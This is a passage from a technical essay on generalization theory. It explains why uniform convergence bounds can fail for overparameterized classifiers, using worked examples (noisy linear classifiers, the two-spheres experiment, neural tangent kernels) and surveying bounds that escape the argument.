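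Every dataset is bad for some classifier, because T is also the negation of T′. To remove all the 1s, we would therefore have to strike out at least one dataset from every such pair. Negation does not change probabilities, so the remaining datasets would have a total probability of at most ½. If δ is below ½, we must keep more than that, so at least one pair remains and the tightest bound is 1, even though the algorithm's gap is zero.

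### A linear classifier with a weak signal

Nobody would train a classifier with that defect on purpose, but ordinary gradient descent can produce something similar. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main example, every input x has two parts:

- The *signal* x₁ has only a few coordinates. It equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1, with equal probability) and u is a fixed vector with ‖u‖² = 1/m.
- The *noise* x₂ has D coordinates, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 32/D. It has nothing to do with the label.

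The classifier predicts the sign of h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 to increase y·h(x) on every training example. The gradient of y·h(x) with respect to the weights is yx, so the trained weights are the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

w₁ = Σᵢ yᵢ · 2yᵢu = 2mu, and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

The signal part w₁ points in exactly the right direction because the labels cancel. The noise part w₂ is a sum of random vectors and does not help classify new inputs.

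With m = 1,000 training examples and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates, the signal has length 2/√1,000, or about 0.06, while the noise has length about √32, or 5.7. The classifier's *label-signed output* y·h(x) is positive when the prediction is right. This output has up to three components.

**The signal** contributes the same amount for every input:

y · w₁·x₁ = y · 2mu · 2yu = 4m‖u‖² = 4.

**An example's own noise** matters only if the example was in the training set, because only then does w₂ include the term yᵢx₂ᵢ. Taking the dot product of that term with the example's noise and multiplying by its label gives yᵢ · yᵢ‖x₂ᵢ‖² = ‖x₂ᵢ‖². This is a sum of a million squares that average 32/D each, so it is very close to 32, with a standard deviation of √(2,048/D), or about 0.05.

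**The noise of the other training examples** contributes a random amount with mean zero. The dot product of two independent noise vectors has a variance of D · (32/D)² = 1,024/D, or about 0.001. The sum of about a thousand such products has a variance of 1.02, and so a standard deviation of about 1.

If we flip the sign of a training example's noise but keep its signal and label, the second component becomes −32. The totals are as follows.

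| Input | Signal | Own noise | Noise of other examples | Label-signed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Fresh example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with negated noise | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets a fresh example wrong only if the random component falls about four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. Getting a training example wrong would take a deviation of about 36 standard deviations, so the training error is almost certainly zero and the generalization gap is about 0.00004. Getting even one negated training example right would take a deviation of about 28 standard deviations, so the classifier almost certainly gets all of them wrong.

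### Proof that the bound is nearly vacuous

Let S′ be the dataset obtained by negating the noise of every example in S. Let ε be 0.00004, the approximate true error of the trained classifier, and let δ be 0.05. The proof must work for every collection A of allowed datasets whose total probability is at least 95%.

1. **S′ has the same distribution as S.** The noise is equally likely to point in any direction and is independent of the signal and the label, so reversing its sign changes no probabilities. When we draw S at random, the chance that S′ is not in A is therefore the same as the chance that S is not in A, at most 5%.
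2. **Some allowed dataset has an allowed negation.** By the union bound, S and S′ are both in A with a probability of at least 90%. In nearly all of these cases, h_S also has a true error of about ε and gets all of S′ wrong, because exceptions to either are extremely rare. A dataset with all four properties must therefore exist.
3. **This dataset makes the bound large.** Since S is allowed, h_S is one of the classifiers that the bound must cover. Since S′ is allowed, the bound must cover the error of h_S on S′ as well. That error is 1 and the true error is ε, so the difference is 1 − ε.

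The argument does not depend on the choice of A, so no choice gives a smaller bound. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is at least about 0.99996, while the generalization gap is about 0.00004.

The general theorem covers any ε above zero and any δ below ¼. It requires D to be at least a constant times m·ln(m/δ) and a constant times m·ln(1/ε). The generalization gap is then at most ε, and the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. δ must be below ¼ because each of four failures can have a probability of up to δ: S is not allowed, S′ is not allowed, the gap is too large, or the classifier gets some of S′ right.

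The argument does not depend on the published constants, which are less reliable than the direct calculation. The constants in the 2019 proof would require about 13.5 million noise coordinates for m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The smaller constants in Nagarajan's thesis would limit the gap in the example to about 5 in a million, but the actual gap is about 39 in a million.

### What the theorem rules out

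As in the MNIST networks, the norm of the weights grows with m. Here ‖w‖ = √(4m + 32m) = 6√m, or about 190. A standard bound for linear classifiers is of order 2B‖w‖/(γ√m), where B is again the largest input length. The √m in ‖w‖ cancels the one in the denominator. With B = 5.7 and a margin γ of 32, which nearly all training examples reach, the bound is about 2.

The theorem shows that describing the trained weights more precisely than by their length cannot make a uniform convergence bound useful here. For instance, it doesn't help to use the facts that w₁ is always exactly 2mu and that w₂ always behaves like a Gaussian vector. The tightest bound already takes into account which classifiers the algorithm returns, and it is nearly vacuous even when every classifier it covers has a true error below ε.

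Many published bounds give each classifier its own value, such as ‖w‖/√m, so that a classifier with small weights gets a better guarantee. These bounds also fail in the example, because both S and S′ are allowed for about 90% of training sets, which forces the value for h_S itself to be at least 1 − ε.

Margin bounds, which count small output margins as partial mistakes, fail here too. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for any margin, the resulting upper bound on the true error is at least ½ with probability greater than δ.

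Setting the noise weights w₂ to zero leads to a good bound, because the resulting classifier has only a few weights and makes no errors in this example. But this bound applies to a different classifier, and the theorem implies that no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original one.

The theorem covers only two-sided bounds. It relies on the error on S′ being far *above* the true error, and a gap in that direction is harmless for someone worried about overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

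Another limit is that the distribution depends on m. Since ‖u‖² is 1/m, the signal is weaker for larger training sets. Suppose we keep the distribution from the example, with ‖u‖² = 1/1,000, and train on 10,000 examples. The signal then contributes 40 to the output, while an example's own noise still contributes 32. A negated training example has an output of about 8, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the classifier gets more than 99% of them right. The theorem thus provides a difficult distribution for every training set size, but it does not show that the bound stays vacuous when the distribution is fixed and the training set grows.

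The original example is also unrealistic in that, if D stays fixed, its gap grows with m, because more training examples add more noise to w₂. Nagarajan and Kolter describe this as an artefact of the simple design, in which the algorithm finds the signal direction exactly. If the algorithm had to estimate that direction from K signal coordinates, the gap would gain a term of about √(K/m). With enough noise coordinates, this term would dominate and the gap would fall as m grew.

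The noise does not have to be high-dimensional, however. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the same result for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, in which only the output weights are trained. One gradient step on an example (x, y) adds y·exp(‖(z + x)/2‖²) to the network's output at z. With D signal and D noise coordinates, the exponent for an unrelated training example is typically about ¾D if it belongs to z's class and ½D if it belongs to the other, so the network classifies a fresh input correctly. But if we reverse the signal and label of a training example and keep its noise, the exponent for the original example is about D. The original then outweighs the other training examples, and the network misclassifies the new one. This only requires D to be on the order of ln m.

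The theorem is consistent with the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for *learnability* in binary classification. Learnability means that some algorithm gets close to the best classifier in a set for every possible data distribution. As Chatterjee and Zielinski note, uniform convergence can still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular distribution.

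The linear example fits this distinction, since even the small set of classifiers that the algorithm returns is not learnable. We can show this by drawing m examples from the original distribution, flipping all their labels, and building a harder distribution that picks one of these mislabelled examples half of the time and an ordinary example otherwise. Some classifier in the set classifies both kinds almost perfectly, because its noise weights can store all the flipped labels. But m training examples from the harder distribution will usually leave out at least a quarter of the mislabelled ones, and an algorithm can only guess the labels of those it hasn't seen. It gets about half of them wrong, so its error is at least about ½ · ¼ · ½ = 1/16, however large m is.

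### The bad dataset and adversarial sensitivity

The points in S′ are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because negating the noise moves an input by about 11.3, twice the length of its noise. Two random examples are only about 8 apart. But the linear classifier has another bad dataset much closer to the training set.

The proof works equally well with a dataset that keeps the noise of each training example but reverses its signal and label. Each input and label in this dataset is the negative of its counterpart in S′. Since h(−x) = −h(x), the label-signed output is again about −28. The new examples also have the same distribution as the training set. Each is only 4‖u‖, or about 0.13, from a training example, which is roughly 2% of the input's length.

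This small step changes the true class but not the classifier's prediction, so the classifier is not sensitive enough at training points. A training example lies about 36/190 = 0.19 from the decision boundary, so the region the classifier assigns to the example's class extends well past the point where the true class changes.

Fresh examples, by contrast, lie close to the boundary, typically at a distance of about 4/190 = 0.02, or 0.4% of their length. A perturbation slightly larger than this, in the direction of the weights, changes the prediction but moves the signal only a ninth of the way to the midpoint between the classes. If we define the true class by which side of the midpoint the signal is on, the perturbed input is an ordinary adversarial example. The classifier that uses only the signal has an input margin of 0.06, three times as large.

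Both effects come from w₂ and neither shows up in the test error, but the proof uses only the first. A classifier can have adversarial examples near all its test inputs without having a bad dataset, because a bad dataset must also have the same distribution as a training set, and perturbations towards the boundary generally do not preserve that distribution. Adversarial sensitivity alone therefore does not show that uniform convergence fails for a network.

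### The conjecture about deep networks

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks with many more weights than training examples behave similarly. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale, which is why the network generalizes. The boundary also has many small fluctuations whose positions depend on the training set, and these make uniform convergence bounds large.

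They describe the idea in terms of very wide networks, which under some conditions behave like linear classifiers applied to many random features φ(x) of the input. The trained weights might then split into two parts, w₁ and w₂, as in the linear example. On most inputs, w₁·φ(x) would determine the prediction, and a uniform convergence bound for w₁ alone might be small. The second part, w₂, would consist of meaningless patterns learned from the particular training examples. On most fresh inputs, w₂·φ(x) would be negligible, but it could still bend the decision boundary in regions where data rarely fall.

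If more data and smaller batches lead the network to learn more of these patterns, the conjecture would explain why the weight norms grew on MNIST even while the test error fell. It might also explain why the best bounds of the time applied only to networks that researchers had modified by compressing them or randomizing their weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that such changes may suppress w₂, and that revisiting those bounds could test the conjecture.

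The evidence for real networks is indirect. The theorems concern a linear classifier and a network with fixed hidden units, each trained with a single gradient step on artificial data. Nagarajan and Kolter also found a bad dataset by experiment for a ReLU network trained in the usual way, again on artificial data. On MNIST they measured norms and bounds, but they did not separate the weights into two parts or find a bad dataset. Finding one would require an alteration of the training images that preserves their distribution and makes the network misclassify nearly all of them. The symmetry of the noise provides such an alteration for the artificial data, but nobody knows the distribution of handwritten digits well enough to prove that an alteration preserves it.

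## The two-spheres experiment and the dispute over its cause

Nagarajan and Kolter found a bad dataset for an ordinary ReLU network using artificial data from an earlier study of adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed this data for *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* so that they would know the data manifold exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centred on the origin. Points on the inner sphere, of radius 1, belong to one class, and points on the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, belong to the other. The class depends only on the input's length, so a classifier that compared this length with 1.15 would never make a mistake.

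### Rare errors close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They attacked it with a version of PGD that kept each altered point on its own sphere, so the true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

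A simpler network in the same study shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ αᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and predicts "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere only if all 500 weights αᵢ lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. At a random point, each coordinate contributes only a little to the sum, so weights that are too large offset weights that are too small, and only their average matters. After training on a million points, most of the weights were outside the permitted range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. An adversary can prevent this cancellation by moving a point towards an axis whose weight is outside the range. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were within the range and there were no adversarial examples.

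On a high-dimensional sphere, even a small set of errors has to be close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the coordinate of a random point along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Among error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. A cap with 1% of the sphere's area starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the average distance to it is only about 0.10. At an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance is still only about 0.23.

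Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound of this form that holds for every classifier, and found that trained networks came close to it. On the spheres data, the only way to make a classifier much less sensitive to adversarial perturbations is to lower its test error. When Stutz and colleagues ran ordinary attacks on image classifiers, the attacks' success was not tied to test error in this way. Zhao doubts that sphere geometry explains practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may lie closer to a structured manifold than to a uniform sphere.

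### Moving every training point to the other sphere

Nagarajan and Kolter used 1,000 dimensions and brought the spheres closer together, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64, cross-entropy loss and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiment. The test error fell roughly in proportion to m^(−0.5), where m is the number of training points, so 16 times as many points cut it to about a quarter.

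They then built a second dataset from the training set. They moved each inner point to the outer sphere by multiplying it by 1.1, moved each outer point to the inner sphere by dividing it by 1.1, and changed the labels to match. The trained network misclassified all of these points, even when there were more than 60,000.

Each point had moved by only 0.1, so the network was not sensitive enough at its training points, like the linear classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter plotted the decision boundary in planes through pairs of points. Near a training point, the boundary bulged away from that point and past the other sphere. In a plane through two test points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

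Nagarajan points out in his thesis that the errors Gilmer and colleagues found need not form a bad dataset, because their attack moved test points in whatever direction led to an error. For example, if all trained networks made their errors in the same tiny region of the sphere, an attack could move every test point there. But datasets drawn entirely from that region would be extremely rare, so a uniform convergence bound could exclude them and remain small.

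The projected training set is different because it has the same distribution as a fresh sample. Directions are uniform on both spheres, so a point moved to the other sphere has the same distribution as the points already there. The two classes must also be equally common for this to hold, because the projection swaps their proportions. If the network fails on the projected set for most training sets, as it did in the experiment, the argument from the linear example applies and even the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is nearly vacuous.

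### A formula for infinitely wide networks

Nagarajan and Kolter observed this failure but did not derive it. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, proved that it also occurs in infinitely wide networks and traced it to a single constant in the network's output.

Their main tool is the *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the output at x. To compute it, one takes the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights, once at x and once at x′, and forms their dot product. In a suitably scaled network, the kernel stops changing during training as the width goes to infinity. Averaged over the random starting weights, training to convergence with a squared loss then gives

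f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the coefficients cᵢ make f match every training target exactly.

Bachmann and colleagues consider ReLU networks whose only bias is the *output bias*, a trainable constant added to the final output. Doubling the input of such a network doubles the output of every hidden layer. The part of the kernel that does not come from the output bias, C(x, x′), doubles as well. The output bias adds the same amount, β², to every value of the kernel, where β is the scale of the bias at the start of training. If we write an input as ru, where r is its length and u is a direction of length 1, then K(ru, xᵢ) = r·C(u, xᵢ) + β². Putting this into the sum gives

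f(ru) = r·g(u) + b, with g(u) = Σᵢ cᵢC(u, xᵢ) and b = β² Σᵢ cᵢ.

So the output changes linearly along any ray from the origin. The slope g(u) can vary with direction, but the starting value b is the same for every ray.

Suppose the radii are 1 and 1.11, the target is +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, and b is 5. A positive output means "inner". An inner training point requires g(u) + 5 = 1, so its direction has a slope of −4. An outer training point requires 1.11·g(u) + 5 = −1, so its direction has a slope of about −5.41. The slope of −4.7 for a fresh direction is an illustrative assumption.

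| Direction | Slope g(u) | Output at radius 1 | Output at radius 1.11 | Radius where the output is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of an inner training point | −4 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Of an outer training point | −5.41 | −0.41 | −1 | 0.925 |
| Fresh | −4.7 | 0.30 | −0.22 | 1.06 |

The output in the direction of an inner training point is still positive at radius 1.11, so the network misclassifies the point's partner on the outer sphere. The output in the direction of an outer training point is already negative at radius 1, so the network also misclassifies that point's partner on the inner sphere. The network classifies both points correctly in the fresh direction. It would do so for any slope between −5 and about −4.50, so it can have a low test error if nearly all fresh directions have slopes in this range. The last column matches the bulges in Nagarajan and Kolter's plots. The boundary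 lies beyond the outer sphere in the directions of inner training points, inside the inner sphere in the directions of outer training points, and between the spheres elsewhere.

The same calculation works for any radii r₁ < r₂. An inner training point has a slope of (1 − b)/r₁, so the output at its partner is r₂(1 − b)/r₁ + b. This is negative, as it should be, only if b exceeds r₂/(r₂ − r₁). For the partner of an outer training point, the condition is that b exceeds r₁/(r₂ − r₁). Neither condition involves the direction, so all the partners on a given sphere become right at once. If a share q of the training points is on the inner sphere, the accuracy on the projected set can take only three values:

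| Value of b | With radii 1 and 1.11 | Accuracy on the projected set |
|---|---|---|
| Below r₁/(r₂ − r₁) | below 9.09 | 0 |
| Between the thresholds | 9.09 to 10.09 | 1 − q |
| Above r₂/(r₂ − r₁) | above 10.09 | 1 |

When the classes are equally common, the middle value is ½, so the uniform convergence bound is still at least about ½, which is no better than guessing.

### More data or a larger output bias

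The value of b is not a setting that one can choose directly, because it depends on the training data and on β. Bachmann and colleagues approximated it by replacing the kernel values with their averages, and found that b rises with the number of training points towards

(r₁ + r₂)/(r₂ − r₁),

which is about 19.2 for radii of 1 and 1.11. With this b and a slope of about −18.2 in every direction, the output is exactly +1 on the whole inner sphere and −1 on the whole outer one. With enough data, the network therefore approaches a function of length alone. On the way, b passes 9.09 and then 10.09, and the accuracy on the projected set should jump from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1.

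When Bachmann and colleagues computed the trained functions for 100-dimensional spheres, the jumps appeared where the theory predicted. They found the same pattern for several depths and for a related kernel that describes networks in which only the last layer is trained. Networks with all layers trained needed more data before the effect disappeared.

Increasing β also raises b, up to a limit that depends on the data. In a test with a fixed number of training points, increasing β alone raised accuracy on the projected set from 0 to 100% and also improved test accuracy. Increasing β is the "simple remedy" in the paper's title. The researchers saw the same jumps when they varied the initial size of the output bias in a finite network with two hidden layers and a width of 1,000, trained by gradient descent with a squared loss.

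The theory also fits two limits that Nagarajan and Kolter reported for their experiment. The network no longer misclassified the whole projected set when there were too many training points for the network's size. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network made no errors on test points or projected ones. For radii of 1 and 2, the thresholds for b are only 1 and 2. However, these thresholds assume a squared loss with targets of +1 and −1, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter used the cross-entropy loss. The theory therefore explains the pattern in their experiment but does not predict its numbers.

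### Splitting off a clean part

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that a trained network is the sum of a simple part and a memorized part. If so, removing the memorized part should leave a function that also classifies the projected set correctly. Bachmann and colleagues tried this using the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, which holds the kernel values for all pairs of training points. Each eigenvector corresponds to a function of the input, and the trained network is a weighted sum of these functions.

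They first kept only the function with the largest weight. It classified all training and test points correctly, while the remaining functions together had no predictive power. But with few training points it still failed on the projected set, and it improved only slowly as they added more. Keeping the ten functions with the largest weights did not help either. No combination they tried did better than guessing on the projected set when the training set was small, so uniform convergence would still give a useless bound for the supposedly clean part.

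This counts against one way of splitting the network, but a different split can work. Replacing the slope g(u) with its average over all directions, ḡ, gives a function of length alone, r·ḡ + b. In the example above, if nearly all fresh directions have slopes close to −4.7, the average will normally be close to −4.7 too, and the averaged function will be right everywhere on both spheres. It has only two adjustable numbers, so a uniform convergence bound for it would be small. But this split requires knowing beforehand that direction is irrelevant, and the bound would apply to the averaged function, not to the trained network.

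### Whether the failure needs radial data

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the effect arises because an input's class depends only on its length, which makes a network vulnerable if its output bias is too small. In their view, the effect is not evidence of a deeper problem with neural networks or their training, and does not apply directly to other datasets.

Their explanation of the two-spheres result is convincing because it predicts when the failure starts and stops, and because changing one constant removes the failure. The two-spheres network was the only one of Nagarajan and Kolter's three examples that they trained in the usual way. If its failure comes from an unusual dataset and a small output bias, it gives little reason to expect the same failure in a network trained on photographs.

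The linear theorem does not depend on any of this. Its classes differ in the direction of the signal, not in length, and its classifier has no hidden layers. An output bias would not help there either, because the label-signed output on the bad dataset is about −28 for both classes, and adding a constant raises it for one class and lowers it equally for the other. Nagarajan and Kolter's network with exponential units also shows that the failure does not require radial data, since its two classes have opposite signals of equal length.

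In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved that uniform convergence can fail for another kind of two-layer network, whose hidden weights are trained. In their task, the signal is one of four vectors of length 1: μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. The first two belong to one class and the last two to the other, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. Each input also contains a random noise vector of fixed length, perpendicular to μ₁ and μ₂. All inputs therefore have the same length, so length cannot distinguish the classes.

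The theorem covers networks whose output margin on the training set is close to the largest that weights of a given size can achieve. Gradient descent tends towards such networks in some settings, but the proof does not analyze a particular training run. For a certain range of signal strengths, all these networks have very low test error, but uniform convergence bounds fail. Glasgow and colleagues also showed that each such network must contain a component that generalizes and one that memorizes the training data, as Nagarajan and Kolter had conjectured for deep networks. The result requires the number of dimensions to be at least a constant multiple of the number of training examples. With far more examples than dimensions, uniform convergence should work, much as the failure on the spheres disappears with enough data.

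Radial data are therefore not necessary. In all these examples, a large part of each input is unrelated to its class, and the classifier partly memorizes that part. This part is the direction on the spheres and the noise in the other tasks.

A larger output bias doesn't make the boundary on the spheres simple either. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that a network can classify the projected set correctly and still have a boundary with many small irregularities. We can check this with the formula of Bachmann and colleagues. If the bias b is 15, every training point and every partner is on the correct side, but the boundary is at a radius of about 1.07 in the directions of inner training points and 1.04 in the directions of outer ones. If we place two new spheres at radii of 1.05 and 1.06 and project the training points onto them as before, the network misclassifies every projected point.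 The boundary stays uneven until b reaches 19.2.

This does not make the tightest bound for the original spheres vacuous, because that bound concerns only data at radii of 1 and 1.11. But in practice nobody knows the distribution that precisely, so a bound usually has to hold for a family of distributions. If the family includes the new spheres and the bound has to cover this network on them, the bound can still fail.

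All of these examples use artificial data with an exact symmetry, and their resemblance to MNIST is loose at best. Nagarajan found that the difference between average training and test margins shrinks with more data on both MNIST and the spheres, though more slowly on the spheres. The two kinds of network therefore behave alike in one respect, but this does not show that a bad dataset exists for handwritten digits.

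Making a bad dataset from real photographs would require an alteration that preserves their distribution. Mirroring them from left to right comes close, but a network that recognizes most new photographs will normally recognize mirrored ones too. A more promising alteration would keep the details that the network has memorized from each photograph and replace the object that determines its class, as the projection keeps each point's direction and changes its distance from the center. One could attempt this with a generative model, but if the network then misclassified the images, the cause might be flaws in them that no new photograph would have.

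## Which generalization bounds escape the argument

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out useful two-sided bounds for the linear classifier. A useful bound can instead limit the generalization gap in only one direction, apply to a different classifier, cover only classifiers that fit the training data, or avoid using a set of classifiers, though each of these changes has a drawback.

### One-sided bounds

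In the linear example, every classifier that the bound has to cover has a true error of at most about 0.00004. An error rate can't be negative, so the true error of these classifiers can't exceed their error on any dataset by more than that. A one-sided bound over the same set is therefore at most 0.00004. Bad datasets do not affect it, because the classifiers' error on them is above their true error.

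This is correct but circular. To use the bound, we would already have to know that every classifier in the set has a low true error. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) illustrates this with a variant of Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial example. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 bits, and the class depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The classifier errs only on the training strings with every bit flipped, so with 1,000 training strings its true error is below 10^(−27) whatever the training set. The flipped strings again form a bad dataset, which makes the two-sided bound close to 1. The one-sided bound is tiny, but we know that only because we already know the rule that determines the class.

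Someone who doesn't know the distribution needs a set of classifiers that works for several distributions. In the linear example, the signal might point along u or along −u. If S is a training set with signal u, reversing every signal and keeping the noise and labels gives a dataset T that is typical for −u, so the bound has to cover the classifier trained on T. That classifier has w₁ = −2mu and the same noise weights as the classifier trained on S. On S, its output times the label is about −4 + 32 = 28, so it fits S perfectly. On fresh examples with signal u, the same product is about −4, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. Even a one-sided bound must then be at least 0.99996.

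Glasgow and colleagues proved that one-sided bounds can fail in settings like this one. They also showed that classifiers generalize when their margin is very close to the largest possible, but may fail completely when it is half that. The linear example fits this. The classifier trained on T has weights of the same length as the original, but its output on S is 28 instead of 36, or 78% of the maximum for that length. A classifier that ignores the signal can reach 94%, so only a margin above that guarantees that a classifier gives the signal any weight in the right direction.

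Nagarajan and Kolter add that they know of no easy way to make the existing tools purely one-sided. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well the classifiers in a set can fit random labels. In the linear example, the noise weights can fit any labels, so this complexity is as large as possible even though every classifier in the set has a tiny true error.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes* bounds look one-sided in their usual form. They concern a randomized classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, one also chooses a reference distribution P, the *prior*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q then satisfies

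kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior. On the left, kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a KL(Q‖P) of 5,000 and no training errors, the true error is at most about 9.5%.

People normally use a network with fixed weights, so the bound needs a further step. One method chooses a distribution Q for each trained classifier, usually centred on its weights, and adds to the bound the amounts by which the randomization changes the classifier's two errors. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in the linear example the result, B, can't be smaller than about 0.22. Ignoring the tiny true error, the argument is as follows:

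1. The bound must cover the trained classifier on its bad dataset, where its error is 1 while its true error is about 0. Randomization changes these two errors by at most B in total. If a is the randomized classifier's error on the bad dataset and b its true error, then a − b is at least 1 − B, and b is at most B.
2. If a is more than e^(3/2), or about 4.5, times b, then kl(a‖b) is so large that B must be close to 1.
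3. Otherwise a − b is at most 3.5b, and so at most 3.5B. Then 1 − B ≤ 3.5B, which makes B at least 0.22.

The argument works because kl(a‖b) is large whenever the two errors differ, whichever is larger. A bound of 0.22 is not strictly vacuous, but it is more than 5,000 times the actual gap. Nagarajan and Kolter reach a similar conclusion for a second method, which uses noise too weak to change a confident prediction. They suspect that no other way of removing the randomness would do better, but they do not prove this.

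The argument does not affect bounds on the randomized classifier itself. Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind in 2017 for networks with many more weights than training examples. However, the guarantee applies to a network with randomly sampled weights, not to the one that training produced.

### Surrogate classifiers

Negrea and colleagues accept that cost and account for it explicitly. They compare the trained classifier h with a *surrogate* Q, a related classifier that depends less on the details of the training data. The expected gap of h is then the sum of three expected differences:

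- the true error of h minus the true error of Q,
- the true error of Q minus the training error of Q,
- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

Uniform convergence only has to deal with the middle difference. The other two require separate arguments.

For the bit strings, the surrogate stores only the last 80 bits of each training string and redraws the other 20 at random for every prediction. This leaves the expected true error unchanged and barely raises the training error. But it cuts the expected error on the bad dataset from almost 1 to about one in a million, because the redrawn bits rarely match. For 1,000 training strings, the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is 0.014, and redrawing 30 bits instead of 20 lowers it to about 0.00001.

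Redrawing too much makes the method useless. If Q no longer depends on the training data, its training error equals the true error of h on average, so the third difference contains the gap the method was meant to bound. Negrea and colleagues warn about this tautology. Redrawing all the noise in the linear example produces it, because the signal part is always 2mu and the new noise part is unrelated to the data, so every training set has the same surrogate.

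Their other example is linear regression with more weights than training examples. We can see how it works in a simple case with 10,000 training examples. Each input has one signal coordinate with variance 1, and the label is that coordinate plus noise of variance 1. The input also has a billion junk coordinates, unrelated to the label, whose variances add up to 100. The algorithm returns the *minimum-norm interpolator*, the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. The surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. These are the approximate mean squared errors:

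| Predictor | Training set | Fresh data | Training set with the label noise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Surrogate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interpolator's true error is close to 1, the lowest any predictor can achieve. Reversing the label noise creates a dataset with the same distribution, on which the interpolator's predictions are off by twice the noise. A two-sided bound must therefore be at least about 3, which is too large to show that the true error is close to 1. The surrogate doesn't depend on the noise, so reversing the noise has no such effect on it.

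Negrea and colleagues proved that two-sided uniform convergence fails for such problems in general. They also proved that it holds for the surrogates under the conditions that Bartlett and colleagues had called *benign*. Roughly, these require the signal to lie in a few strong directions and the rest of the variance to be spread over very many weak ones. The difference between the two training errors equals the label noise, so it does not shrink with more data. The proof also needs a direct calculation of how much the fitted noise harms new predictions, so uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

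### Bounds for interpolators only

The bad dataset is a problem for two-sided bounds because they have to cover classifiers that fit some other dataset. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) proposes covering only predictors that have zero error on the actual training set and a weight norm below a certain limit. A predictor that interpolates one set of labels does not fit the same inputs with their noise reversed, so the bound for the reversed dataset excludes it.

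The regression example shows why the length of the weights can then limit the true error. Consider any interpolator whose signal weight is wrong by an amount a. After the signal coordinate has made its contribution, errors with a mean square of about 1 + a² remain on the training examples, and the junk weights have to fit them. The junk parts of the inputs each have a squared length of 100 and are nearly perpendicular, so this takes junk weights with a squared length of at least 10,000(1 + a²)/100. On fresh data the junk weights have almost no effect, so the true error is also about 1 + a². For every interpolator w at once, therefore, up to small corrections,

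true error ≤ 100‖w‖²/10,000.

An interpolator with exactly the right signal weight has a squared length of about 1 + 100 = 101. The minimum-norm interpolator can't be longer, so its true error is at most about 1.01, slightly above the best possible value of 1.

Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a general version for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Their bound covers the interpolators in any set of weight vectors and depends on how large the set is in random directions. When the set contains all weight vectors up to a given length, the bound recovers the conditions for benign overfitting from Bartlett and colleagues.

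A limit on the weights, or something similar, is essential. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies products of weight matrices, a simplified model of a neural network, with weights drawn at random until some fit the data instead of being trained. It proves that as the matrices get wider, weights found this way generalize no better than random weights chosen without looking at the data, although gradient descent is known to generalize well on such problems. If the model has no nonlinear units, however, generalization becomes perfect as layers are added. So whether most weights that fit the data generalize depends on the architecture, and where most do not, a bound that covers all of them must be large.

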